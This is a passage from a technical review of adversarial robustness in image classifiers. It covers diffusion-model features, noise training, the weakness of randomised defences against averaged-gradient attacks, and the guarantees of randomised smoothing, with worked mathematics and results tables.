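Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, use the diffusion model a second time. As it removes noise from an image, it computes internal features that describe the image's content. During adversarial training, their method gives the classifier an attacked image and the diffusion model the original with a little noise added. An extra loss term trains the classifier's features, after a small trainable conversion, to point in the same direction as the diffusion model's. The diffusion model stays fixed during training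 and is not used afterwards, so the finished classifier is no slower.

The gains in accuracy under AutoAttack are consistent but mostly small:

| Dataset and network | Generated images | Without diffusion features | With diffusion features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network, 34 layers | None | 55.27% | 57.71% |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network, 28 layers | 20 million | 67.31% | 67.86% |
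| CIFAR-10, medium transformer | 50 million | 71.31% | 72.03% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 54.34% | 56.42% |

The 72.03% improves on Wu and colleagues' medium transformer after 2,000 epochs but does not beat their record. Clean accuracy also rose in every case, by more than four points for the network without generated images. On ImageNet, the four million generated images had already raised ConvNeXt-B from 49.40% to 54.34%, so they help there too, at least for a network that starts from strong pre-training.

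Huang and colleagues tested whether these features helped only because the diffusion model had learned from noisy images. They trained the same part of the diffusion model's architecture as an ordinary classifier on noisy images and used its features instead. Robust accuracy fell from 64.09% to 62.62%, below the 63.35% that Wang and colleagues' method reaches without such features. The benefit evidently depends on learning to remove the noise. Features from the noisy classifier also made the robust network more sensitive to fine detail, which attacks tend to exploit.

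They doubt that image quality is the main reason generated images help, citing earlier work showing that diffusion images are easier to classify than real ones. In their own analysis, a network trained with generated images kept almost all its accuracy when limited to 11 directions in its feature space, compared with 14 for one trained without them. They suggest that generated images lead the network to learn simpler features that generalise well. The difference between 11 and 14 is weak evidence for this, and they present the idea as a possibility for later work.

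The evidence that quality has some effect is stronger. Bartoldson and colleagues made five of their seven grades of image with the same generator, changing only the number of noise-removal steps, and networks trained on the rougher images did worse. But those images covered a wide range of quality, from an FID of 1.82 to 35.54, and Gowal and colleagues' blurs helped despite their very poor quality. Poor images clearly limit how much generated data can help, but it is still unknown whether improving images that already look perfect would make networks much more robust. The predicted rise in the ceiling from 84% to 90% depends on that further improvement.

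### Larger datasets without adversarial training

Carmon and colleagues' extra images gave no robustness under ordinary training, and a much larger dataset did little better against strong attacks. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) reports tests of a vision transformer trained first on ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet, and then on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy was 97.88%, higher than that of any robust network above, but five of the eight attacks reduced its accuracy below 1%.

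Larger datasets do help against changes that nobody has optimised to fool the network. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They covered photographs with geometric patterns, pasted in other objects, and used noisy, blurred and artistic versions, with no limit on the size of the change. On average, the attack success rate followed

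success rate (%) = 55.53 − 3.16 log₁₀(number of training images)

so ten times as much data lowers it by about three points. Going from the smallest dataset to the largest, an increase of about 18,000 times, takes it from roughly 36% to 23%. Ten times as many parameters lowers it by 13.4 points. Models with more data also tended to be larger, so even the three points may be partly due to size.

The choice of images also mattered. The attacks succeeded least often, 10.3% of the time, against DINOv2-G, which learned without labels from a carefully selected collection. Models trained on about 155 times as many images from the web came close to that rate. None of the attacks used a model's gradients or searched for its weakest point, so Zimmerli and colleagues' evaluation is closer to a test of natural corruption than to AutoAttack.

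## Why does adding random noise help, and why is it weaker than training on attacks?

Training on noisy images encourages a network to ignore small changes, which is what robustness requires. Random noise also takes almost no computation to generate, whereas adversarial training needs extra gradient calculations to find each perturbation. But a random change is almost never close to as harmful as the worst one, and the difference grows as images get larger.

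### Where and when the noise enters

Consider one unit in a network, which computes w·x from its inputs x and weights w. Designers can add noise with standard deviation σ in three places:

- Noise on the inputs typically shifts the result by about σ‖w‖₂, so large weights amplify it.
- Noise on the weights typically shifts the result by about σ‖x‖₂, so large inputs amplify it.
- Noise on the activations, which are the values that layers pass on, works like input noise for the next layer.

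Adding noise during training changes which parameters the network learns, while adding it at test time leaves the parameters unchanged but makes the network's answers and gradients random. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) found that adding noise only at test time cut a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to about 20% before any attack. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that a noise level of only 0.02 reduced a network's accuracy to chance. Training that network with noise restored its accuracy, so defences that use noise at test time almost always train with it too.

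### How small noise penalises the gradient

Christopher Bishop showed in 1995 that training with a little input noise is roughly the same as adding a penalty on the model's gradient. Let η be noise whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance σ². For small noise, the loss at the noisy input is approximately

L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + η·∇L(x) + ½ Σ ηᵢηⱼHᵢⱼ

where the sum runs over all pairs of input values and Hᵢⱼ is the second derivative of the loss for that pair. Now average over the noise. The middle term vanishes because each ηᵢ is as often positive as negative. In the last term, the pairs with i ≠ j vanish because the entries are independent, and ηᵢ² averages σ². This leaves

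average of L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + (σ²/2)(H₁₁ + … + H_dd)

Bishop's penalty appears when the loss is the squared error, ½(f(x) − t)², where f(x) is the model's output and t is the target. Differentiating twice gives

Hᵢᵢ = (∂f/∂xᵢ)² + (f(x) − t) ∂²f/∂xᵢ²

For a model that fits well, the errors f(x) − t are positive about as often as negative, so the second part averages out. The loss with noise is then approximately

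ordinary loss + (σ²/2)‖∇f(x)‖₂²

Training with noise therefore favours a model whose output changes slowly around the training images. With the usual classification loss, if the model's probability pₖ for each class k is accurate, the same steps give a penalty of (σ²/2) Σ ‖∇pₖ‖₂²/pₖ.

Liu and colleagues used the same expansion for noise inside a network. They concluded that noise training limits how fast the loss can change anywhere, but they assumed a bowl-shaped loss, which deep networks do not have. Bishop's approximation holds only very close to each image, so it does not rule out a sharp change slightly further away.

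### Random changes and the worst change

An attacker chooses the change that raises the loss most. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, that change raises the loss by about ε‖∇L(x)‖₁. This increase comes from the first-order term, which averages to zero under random noise. The average effect of noise comes from the second-order term, so halving the noise cuts that effect to a quarter, whereas halving ε only halves the damage from an attack.

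The linear model behind FGSM shows how large the difference is. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, every weight has absolute size m, and noise moves each value up or down by 8/255 at random. The random signs mostly cancel, so the typical shift in the score is

ε‖w‖₂ = εm√d = (8/255) × 55.4 × m ≈ 1.7m

The worst change shifts the score by about 96m, which is roughly 55 (√3,072) times as much as the random noise does. If the weights vary in size, the ratio is somewhat smaller (about 44 for normally distributed weights). With equal weights, the ratio rises to about 390 for a 224 × 224 pixel image, a common size for ImageNet networks.

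In the earlier example with m = 0.05, the worst change cuts the probability of the correct class from 90% to 7%, but a typical random change only moves it to about 89% or 91%. By the formula above, the noise raises the average loss by only about 0.0003, compared with 2.6 for the attack, so making the model resist such noise would barely reduce the training loss.

This helps to explain why noise training hardly protected the MNIST networks of Goodfellow and colleagues against FGSM. Their control experiment used two kinds of noise, each with the same maximum size as the attack, 0.25:

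| Changes used in training | Error under FGSM | Average confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Random value between −0.25 and 0.25 for each pixel | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| −0.25 or 0.25 at random for each pixel | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| FGSM | 17.9% | 81.4% |

Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a random change often lowers the loss, which makes the training example easier. They describe adversarial training as a search through the possible noisy images for the few that are hard to classify.

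### The case for larger noise

The control experiment limited the noise and the attack to the same size, but noise can be much larger than an attack and still leave an image recognisable. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that adversarial examples and errors under such noise have a common cause, a decision boundary too close to the image.

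For a linear classifier the connection is exact. If an image is a Euclidean distance r from the boundary, noise crosses the boundary only when its component in that one direction exceeds r. The error rate under noise is therefore

μ = Q(r/σ)

where Q(z) is again the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 implies that r is about 0.23. On a CIFAR-10 image, the noise itself has a typical length of 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.5, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy copy.

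Ford and colleagues tested whether deep networks follow the same rule. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then searched for the nearest error with PGD. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance to that error was close to the linear prediction for most images. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than predicted.

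They also used a theorem that holds for any classifier. If the error rate under noise is μ, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within σQ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For this limit to reach 0.5 when σ is 0.1, a classifier may misclassify no more than about three noisy copies in ten million. The theorem concerns attacks that start from noisy images. For unaltered images, the evidence for the link comes from the measurements. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network is an exception to this link. It was much more robust to attacks than an ordinary network, but its accuracy under noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with the ordinary network's 96.9%. The thresholding in its first layer makes it far from linear.

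If the boundary is the common problem, training with large noise should help against attacks. Ford and colleagues found that it helped, but less than adversarial training did. Noise training had clearer benefits on natural corruptions. They tested CIFAR-10 networks on a standard benchmark that applies many kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. During training, they added noise of a random strength, up to the stated maximum, to each image.

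| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Noise up to σ = 0.1 | Noise up to σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all types | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% | 74.7% |
| Shot noise (grain as in low light) | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% | 84.6% |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | 90.0% | 82.9% |
| Reduced contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% | 41.5% |

Training with moderate noise did as well on average as adversarial training and took a fraction of the computation. Both methods did badly on low contrast and fog, and stronger noise lowered the average below that of ordinary training. Evidently, a network can become stable against one kind of change while becoming more fragile to another.

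The gains can also depend on small details, such as whether the corrupted images have been compressed as JPEGs. On ImageNet, noise training raised average accuracy under corruption from 45.0% to 52.6%, but only from 38.8% to 42.7% when the images were compressed. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, the noise-trained network classified 57% of images correctly without compression but only 10% with it, although people can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

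Much like adversarial training, noise training works better on the training data than on new data. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of σ = 0.15 correctly classified 99.9% of noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images. By the argument from distance, this many test errors mean that many test images still have adversarial examples nearby.

### Noise inside the network

Liu and colleagues' random self-ensemble adds noise to the image and again before every later convolution layer, both in training and in use. It runs each input through the network several times with fresh noise and averages the probabilities. About ten runs gave most of the benefit, though the main tests used 50.

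Training minimises the average of −log p over the noise, where p is the probability of the correct label. This average is an upper bound on the ensemble's loss, so reducing it lowers the highest value that loss can take. For example, if two runs give the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their average loss is 0.65, while the ensemble's average probability of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.51.

The tests used the Carlini–Wagner attack on VGG-16, a standard image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. The attack balances keeping the change to the image small against fooling the network, and a larger constant c puts more weight on fooling it. The attack took the added noise into account.

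| Attack strength c | No defence | FGSM training | Random self-ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30.38% | 27.00% | 90.00% |
| 0.06 | 5.06% | 4.13% | 79.44% |
| 0.2 | 2.19% | 1.44% | 34.75% |

Multi-step adversarial training did slightly better than the ensemble but took about ten times as long. The ensemble looked weaker under PGD. *Parametric Noise Injection* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2018) lists the ensemble's accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 40%, compared with 46.1% for adversarial training alone, although the networks differ.

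Rakin and colleagues combined noise with adversarial training and let the network learn how much noise to use. Their method replaces a value v, which may be an input, an activation or a weight, with

v + αη

where η is random noise with the same standard deviation as the layer's own values, and α is a learned number, usually one for each layer. Tying the noise to the layer's scale prevents the network from escaping it by making all its values larger, as Goodfellow and colleagues' networks had done when the perturbations were in hidden layers.

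Without adversarial training, α shrank almost to zero in every layer and accuracy under PGD was 0%. α shrank because, as Bishop showed, noise adds a penalty to the ordinary loss, and the easiest way to remove the penalty is to remove the noise. With adversarial training, the first few layers kept substantial noise. The table shows results for a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 under seven steps of PGD at 8/255.

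| Location of the noise | Clean accuracy, noise on | PGD, noise on | PGD, noise off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (adversarial training alone) | – | – | 39.14% |
| Weights | 84.89% | 45.94% | 31.45% |
| Inputs | 85.10% | 43.25% | 34.87% |
| Activations | 85.22% | 43.83% | 33.93% |

The apparent gain of almost seven points from adding noise to the weights came from randomness during the attack. When Rakin and colleagues switched the noise off in the trained network, its accuracy fell well below that of adversarial training alone, so the learned weights were less robust. The noise did not always harm the weights, though. A 56-layer network reached 41.6% accuracy with the noise off, compared with 40.1% for adversarial training alone.

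### Averaging the attacker's gradients

An attacker who computes one gradient through a noisy network gets a noisy answer. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-tested randomised defences with a simple remedy, called expectation over transformation. At every step, the attacker draws the noise T times and averages the gradients:

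(1/T) Σ ∇L(x, y, zₜ)

where zₜ is the noise in draw t. Averaging reduces the random part of the gradient by a factor of √T and leaves the useful part unchanged. Suppose the true gradient for one pixel is a fifth of the standard deviation of the noise around it. A single draw gives the correct sign 58% of the time, little better than a coin toss. An average of 25 draws gives it 84% of the time.

The defences that failed against these attacks included one that randomly dropped activations and another that randomly resized and padded the image. Liu and colleagues note that accuracy can be close to zero when the attacker accounts for the defence.

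Athalye and colleagues also listed five common signs of gradient masking:

- One-step attacks work better than multi-step attacks.
- Black-box attacks work better than white-box attacks.
- Attacks with no size limit do not always succeed.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not make attacks more successful.

Rakin and colleagues reported that their method showed none of these signs and still beat adversarial training alone after 100 steps of PGD. But more steps are a poor substitute for averaging. With a fixed step size, noise sends later steps in the wrong direction as often as earlier ones, so accuracy can level off before the attack has found the worst change.

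Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, repeated the method on ImageNet and attacked it with averaged gradients. The attack averaged 25 gradients at each step against a ResNet-50 trained on 100 of the classes, and five against DeiT-S, a vision transformer trained on all 1,000. The perturbation budget was 4/255.

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD | PGD with averaged gradients |
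|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no noise | 78.12% | 50.94% | – |
| ResNet-50, noise on weights | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| ResNet-50, noise on activations | 82.08% | 55.12% | 42.64% |
| DeiT-S, no noise | 65.04% | 27.24% | – |
| DeiT-S, noise on weights | 68.77% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

The ResNet-50 with noisy weights went from an apparent gain of almost ten points to a loss of more than six. Every other variant that Popovic and colleagues tried also fell below its noise-free counterpart. Accuracy on unaltered images rose by up to four points, so the noise seems to have traded some robustness for this accuracy.

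They used the fast one-step training of Wong and colleagues rather than the multi-step training of Rakin and colleagues, so their results do not show how far the CIFAR-10 scores would fall. The results do show that a defence can pass all five checks even when its gains come from misleading gradients.

Accuracy under plain Gaussian noise is another useful check on a defence, because measuring it requires no gradients. Ford and colleagues tested several ImageNet defences that Athalye and colleagues had broken, and none of the defences improved accuracy under this noise.

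### What randomness can add in principle

A randomised classifier has one real advantage, which is that the attacker must choose a change before the noise is drawn. If error(δ, z) is 1 when the classifier with noise z gets the changed image wrong and 0 otherwise, then

max over δ of the average error(δ, z) ≤ average over z of the max error(δ, z)

The left side is the robust error of the randomised classifier, and the right side is the average robust error of the fixed classifiers it chooses from. Suppose there are two such classifiers and an attacker can fool either one on a given image, but no single change fools both. Each classifier then has a robust accuracy of 0% on that image, while choosing between them at random gives 50%.

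Random noise adds no protection when one change to the input fools every noisy version of the network. This is common, because adversarial examples often transfer even between separately trained networks, and noisy versions of one network are usually far more alike than separate networks are.

In a two-class problem, a majority vote over independent random draws helps if each draw is more likely to be right than wrong, and harms if it is more likely to be wrong. If each draw is right 60% of the time, a majority of 51 draws is right about 93% of the time. If an attack reduces each draw to 40%, the majority is right only about 7% of the time. Liu and colleagues saw this pattern in their ensemble, where averaging 50 runs beat a single run by about eight points under weaker attacks but did worse under the strongest ones. Randomised smoothing uses a large enough majority to prove that no sufficiently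 small change to the input can alter the prediction.

### Training for most changes instead of the worst

Some applications have no attacker, and the concern is how often a random disturbance causes an error. A model's probabilistic robustness is the probability that a random change leaves its answer correct. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) presents a training method designed to improve it.

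Their method alters each training image by alternating random noise with gradient steps, which raise the loss while keeping the image close to the original. It then gives the altered images in a batch the weights

wᵢ = exp(−βLᵢ) / Σ exp(−βLⱼ)

where Lᵢ is the loss on image i. The most extreme adversarial examples therefore count for less.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the weighted gradient approaches the average gradient over random noise in the exact version of their method, which uses many altered copies of each image and a β matched to the attack. In theory, then, the method approaches ordinary noise training. Their practical version uses one altered copy per image and a much smaller β, such as 0.001. At that value, an image with a loss of 5 gets only 0.5% less weight than one with a loss of 0, so the practical method is closer to adversarial training with a randomised attack.

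The table compares ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The last two columns give probabilistic robustness at two sizes of random change. These figures often exceed clean accuracy, so they appear to cover only images that the network classified correctly before the change.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD | Random changes, scale 0.1 | Random changes, scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.75% | 0.00% | 49.82% | 16.36% |
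| PGD | 82.00% | 45.80% | 95.26% | 77.03% |
| TRADES | 79.62% | 48.78% | 94.33% | 77.33% |
| Probabilistic | 82.44% | 32.53% | 95.53% | 80.62% |

PGD training already provides most of the protection against random changes. The probabilistic method adds 3.6 points at the larger scale but loses 13 points under PGD, which is a bad trade wherever a real attacker is likely. The weights explain little of the gain on this network, since the score at the larger scale was still 79.81% without them.

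### An oscillating network with a high score

Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, obtained a high score without adversarial training or added noise, using a network of artificial oscillators. Each unit holds a direction on a circle instead of a single number, and connected units repeatedly influence each other's directions. The idea is that an attack on a few units will have less effect if their neighbours pull them back into line. The starting directions are random, which makes the network a randomised classifier. The network first learned, without labels, to predict the features of one altered view of an image from another, and then trained on labelled images in the ordinary way.

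AutoAttack has a separate version for randomised models. It runs two forms of Auto-PGD, here with gradients averaged over 20 draws, and leaves out the other attacks in the standard set. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the oscillating network scored 76.63% on this test, with a clean accuracy of 86.81%. That is nominally above the 74.97% of Wu and colleagues' transformer, but the tests differ and other attacks gave different results:

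| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Square Attack | 81.81% |
| AutoAttack, randomised version | 76.63% |
| PGD with 100 steps and averaged gradients | 76.10% |
| PGD examples made on a separate ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

The most successful attack did not use the oscillating network's gradients. An attacker with full access could have submitted the same images, so the white-box attacks missed many adversarial examples. White-box attacks doing worse than black-box ones is the second warning sign on Athalye and colleagues' list. The network's true robust accuracy is at most 70.59%, and Habibi and colleagues accept that stronger adaptive attacks may lower that figure.

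The random starting directions are probably not the cause, since a version without them scored 76.81%. Averaging more gradients would not help an attack on that version. The repeated updates inside the network may produce misleading gradients. When each unit held a direction in four dimensions instead of two, the score fell to 0.03%, even though clean accuracy rose to 92.06%. Habibi and colleagues suggest that the two-dimensional units keep features tightly coupled, which stops the features from following an attack. The drop would also make sense if the two-dimensional version mainly obstructed the attacker's gradients.

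Some of the robustness seems real. The network was more accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50 under Gaussian noise, a test that the defences broken by Athalye and colleagues had failed. It also averaged 82.61% on the CIFAR-10 corruption benchmark. Training it took about 358 times less computation than training Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, which makes the design worth testing further. Researchers could run all four standard AutoAttack attacks on the version with fixed starting directions, along with attacks built for its repeated updates, because it always gives the same answer for a given input.

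## What does randomised smoothing guarantee?

Randomised smoothing classifies an image by majority vote over copies with Gaussian noise added, so it helps only while the network gets most of the copies right. An attacker who makes a small change to the image can shift the vote shares only by a limited amount, whatever network classifies the copies. A large majority for one class therefore proves that the same class wins on every nearby image.

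The method starts from any classifier f, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give for a noisy copy:

g(x) = the class c for which f(x + noise) = c has the highest probability

The noise on each pixel value is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability of the most likely class and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g gives the same answer after any change with a Euclidean length below

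R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. The theorem still holds with a lower bound in place of p_A and an upper bound in place of p_B. The runner-up's probability is at most 1 − p_A, and substituting this bound for p_B gives the simpler radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

If σ = 0.5 and p_A is at least 0.9, then R = 0.5 × 1.28 ≈ 0.64. On a CIFAR-10 image, an attacker could change one colour value by 64% of its range, or each of the 3,072 values by almost 3/255 of its range, without changing the prediction.

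A certified prediction may still be wrong. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a certificate for a confidently wrong prediction only guarantees that the prediction stays wrong for nearby inputs. Certified accuracy therefore also requires the predicted label to be correct.

### Why a flat boundary is the worst case

The proof is easiest with two classes. Suppose f assigns class A to a share p of the noisy copies of x. Moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of copies with it, so points in the direction of δ become more likely and points behind become less likely. At a point z, the new probability density divided by the old one is

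exp(δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²))

This ratio depends only on how far z lies along δ. The base classifier that loses the most votes for A therefore assigns A to exactly the points with the lowest ratios. Those points fill a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Any other region with the same share p has points that lose less probability in place of some of these. Statisticians use the same argument, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, to find the most powerful test between two hypotheses.

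In this worst case the boundary starts at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the image. The change brings the image closer by ‖δ‖, and the share of votes for A falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

A's share is guaranteed to stay above half if ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p). In the example, a change of length 0.5 can reduce A's share from 90% to 61% at worst, and reducing it to 50% takes a length of at least 0.64. With more classes, the runner-up's share is, by the same reasoning, at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ), which equals the lower limit on A's share when ‖δ‖ = R.

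Ford and colleagues used the same distance, σΦ⁻¹(p), to predict how far away an ordinary network's nearest error would be. Their prediction is exact only for linear classifiers, but the distance is a proven minimum for the smoothed classifier.

The proof does not depend on how f works, so it applies to networks of any size. When Cohen and colleagues wrote, exact verification methods could not handle networks with more than about 100,000 internal values. The guarantee is also the strongest possible from vote shares alone, because for any change longer than the guarantee covers, the smoothed answer changes for some base classifier with the same p_A and p_B.

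The first certificates of this kind came from differential privacy, a field that designs randomised computations whose output probabilities barely change when one person's record changes. Lécuyer and colleagues applied its mathematics to pixels instead of records and trained the first certified ImageNet classifier. Li and colleagues then improved the guarantee with tools from information theory. Both proofs gave a smaller radius than R for the same votes. *Position* (2025) rates Cohen and colleagues' approach the best performing of the three.

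### Certifying by sampling

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. For each image, their procedure

1. classifies 100 noisy copies and takes the most common class as the candidate;
2. classifies 100,000 new noisy copies and counts the votes for the candidate;
3. computes a lower limit for p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence;
4. returns the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower limit) if the limit is above one half, and otherwise abstains.

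If the classifier assigns the candidate class to 90,300 of the 100,000 copies, the lower limit is about 0.90, which gives the radius of 0.64 at σ = 0.5. The same proportion of only 1,000 copies lowers the limit to about 0.87 and the radius to 0.56.

At this confidence level, each run has at most a 0.1% chance of returning too large a radius. Certified accuracy counts an abstention as a failure.

Sampling also limits the radius, even for a perfect network. If all n copies agree, the lower limit is 0.001^(1/n), so the radius cannot exceed 2.46σ with 1,000 copies, 3.20σ with 10,000 or 3.81σ with 100,000. Raising this maximum much further takes an enormous number of copies.

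On ImageNet, predicting a label without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, compared with 110 seconds for a certificate. The prediction procedure abstains when the vote is too close, which happened for 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. The certificate guarantees that g's answer stays the same within the certified radius, but an attacker can still make the procedure abstain by making a change just inside that radius that brings the vote close to a tie.

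Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet test images with a ResNet-50 as the base classifier:

| ℓ2 radius | Noise σ | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (127/255) | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

### From Euclidean length to pixel limits

Most results for adversarial training use an ℓ∞ budget. For an image with d values, an ℓ2 certificate of radius ε√d covers every change within an ℓ∞ budget of ε. On CIFAR-10, this radius is 0.435 for a budget of 2/255 and 1.74 for a budget of 8/255.

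Certifying the smaller radius is practical, and Carmon and colleagues' certified accuracy of 63.8% was for 2/255. The larger radius is very hard to certify. At σ = 0.5, more than 99.97% of the noisy copies would have to get the same label. The best method in the main CIFAR-10 comparison in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) certified 8.83% of images at a radius of 1.75. The best adversarially trained network keeps 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, though without a proof that it would withstand other attacks.

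Gaussian noise suits the ℓ2 norm because it has no preferred direction. If only the vote shares are known, the changes that a certificate can cover form exactly an ℓ2 ball. The changes within an ℓ∞ budget instead form a cube, whose corners are √d times as far from the centre as its faces. A ball that covers the cube must reach those corners, so it also contains many changes outside the ℓ∞ budget, such as turning one colour value from 0 to 255. The smoothed classifier has to withstand these changes too before the certificate can cover the cube.

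The mismatch grows with the size of the image. For 224 × 224 pixels, √d is about 388, so covering the usual ImageNet perturbation budget of 4/255 requires a radius of 6.1. At σ = 1, certifying that radius would take about 12 billion noisy copies of the image, and the classifier would have to give them all the same label.

Larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 image produces a 56 × 56 image with a quarter of the noise, so the larger image can take roughly four times as much noise and have an ℓ2 radius four times as large. But √d is also four times as large, so the equivalent ℓ∞ limit is no better. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would suit other norms, and researchers have since developed several.

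### Training the base classifier

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but a classifier that cannot recognise noisy images yields few useful certificates. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of 27.7, more than 40 times the radius of 0.64 in the example. The noisy copies look nothing like ordinary photographs, so Cohen and colleagues, like Lécuyer's group before them, trained the base classifier on images with the same level of noise.

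Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, separated the effects of smoothing from those of training on noise. Smoothing was ineffective without noise in training, but training on noise gave some robustness to attacks even without smoothing.

They also proved that, above a certain noise level, training with noise can prevent a model from fitting labels that it could fit before. The vote can lose accuracy too, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose the correct label is B between −0.5 and 0.5 and A everywhere else, and the base classifier is always correct. At σ = 1, even an input at 0 has only a 38% chance of staying between −0.5 and 0.5 after noise, so the vote returns A there and at every other input. At σ = 0.5 the chance is 68%, and the vote still returns B near the middle. Under heavy noise, the vote therefore never returns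 classes that occupy small or narrow regions.

Hadi Salman and colleagues improved certificates by adding adversarial training. Their method, SmoothAdv, searches for a change to the input, within an ℓ2 limit, that fools the smoothed classifier, then trains the base classifier on the changed input. Other methods train the network to have a larger certified radius (MACER) or to give consistent answers for different noisy copies of the same input.

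Salman and colleagues later found a way to use an ordinary classifier by putting a denoiser in front of it. This approach, denoised smoothing, needs no new theorem, because the denoiser and the classifier together are just another base classifier. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used an existing diffusion model as the denoiser and trained nothing. *Beyond Classification* (2025) sets out the steps:

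1. Add Gaussian noise to the image.
2. Find the stage t at which the diffusion model expects that much noise, which is where σ² = (1 − αₜ)/αₜ, and multiply the noisy image by √αₜ.
3. Remove the noise in one step.
4. Classify the result.

The number αₜ describes how much of the original image remains at stage t. If σ is 0.5 on the diffusion model's own pixel scale, αₜ is 0.8. These steps are then repeated with new noise for each vote.

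Carlini and colleagues certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, which was 14 percentage points above the previous best and 30 above earlier denoised smoothing. They denoised in a single step, although diffusion models normally take many. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports that extra denoising steps add their own randomness, which lowers clean accuracy.

The denoised image is not quite the original. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, write it as

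original image + σ × (true noise − estimated noise)

on the diffusion model's scale. An ordinary classifier has never seen images with these leftover errors. Carlini and colleagues had already found that fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images helps. Hedayatnia and colleagues choose the noise adversarially, taking a gradient step that makes the denoised image harder to classify, and fine-tune on those images.

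The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer residual network as the classifier. The first two rows are scores from the original papers.

| Method | ℓ2 0.25 | ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ2 0.75 | ℓ2 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noise (Cohen and colleagues) | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% | 22.0% |
| SmoothAdv | 74.9% | 63.4% | 51.9% | 39.6% |
| Diffusion denoiser, ordinary classifier | 61.4% | 45.2% | 30.6% | 23.0% |
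| Diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned on random noise | 69.6% | 57.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| Diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned on adversarial noise | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |

Adversarial training raised certified accuracy by 14 to 20 points over training on noise alone. The diffusion denoiser helped most at larger radii, and only after fine-tuning. The 2.7-point lead over SmoothAdv at a radius of 0.75 is close to the sampling error, because Hedayatnia and colleagues tested their method on 500 images.

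The ImageNet test used only 100 images. At a radius of 0.5, adversarial noise gave 74% certified accuracy and random noise 68%, a difference of six images. At 1.0, the figures were 64% and 59%. The improvement appeared at every radius tested, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

### Noise chosen for each image

More noise allows a larger radius but makes images harder to recognise. A large BEiT vision transformer classifies 88.6% of ImageNet validation images correctly without smoothing. When Sun and colleagues put a diffusion denoiser in front of a BEiT model and smoothed the combination, clean accuracy was 74.4% at σ = 0.5 and 56.0% at σ = 1.

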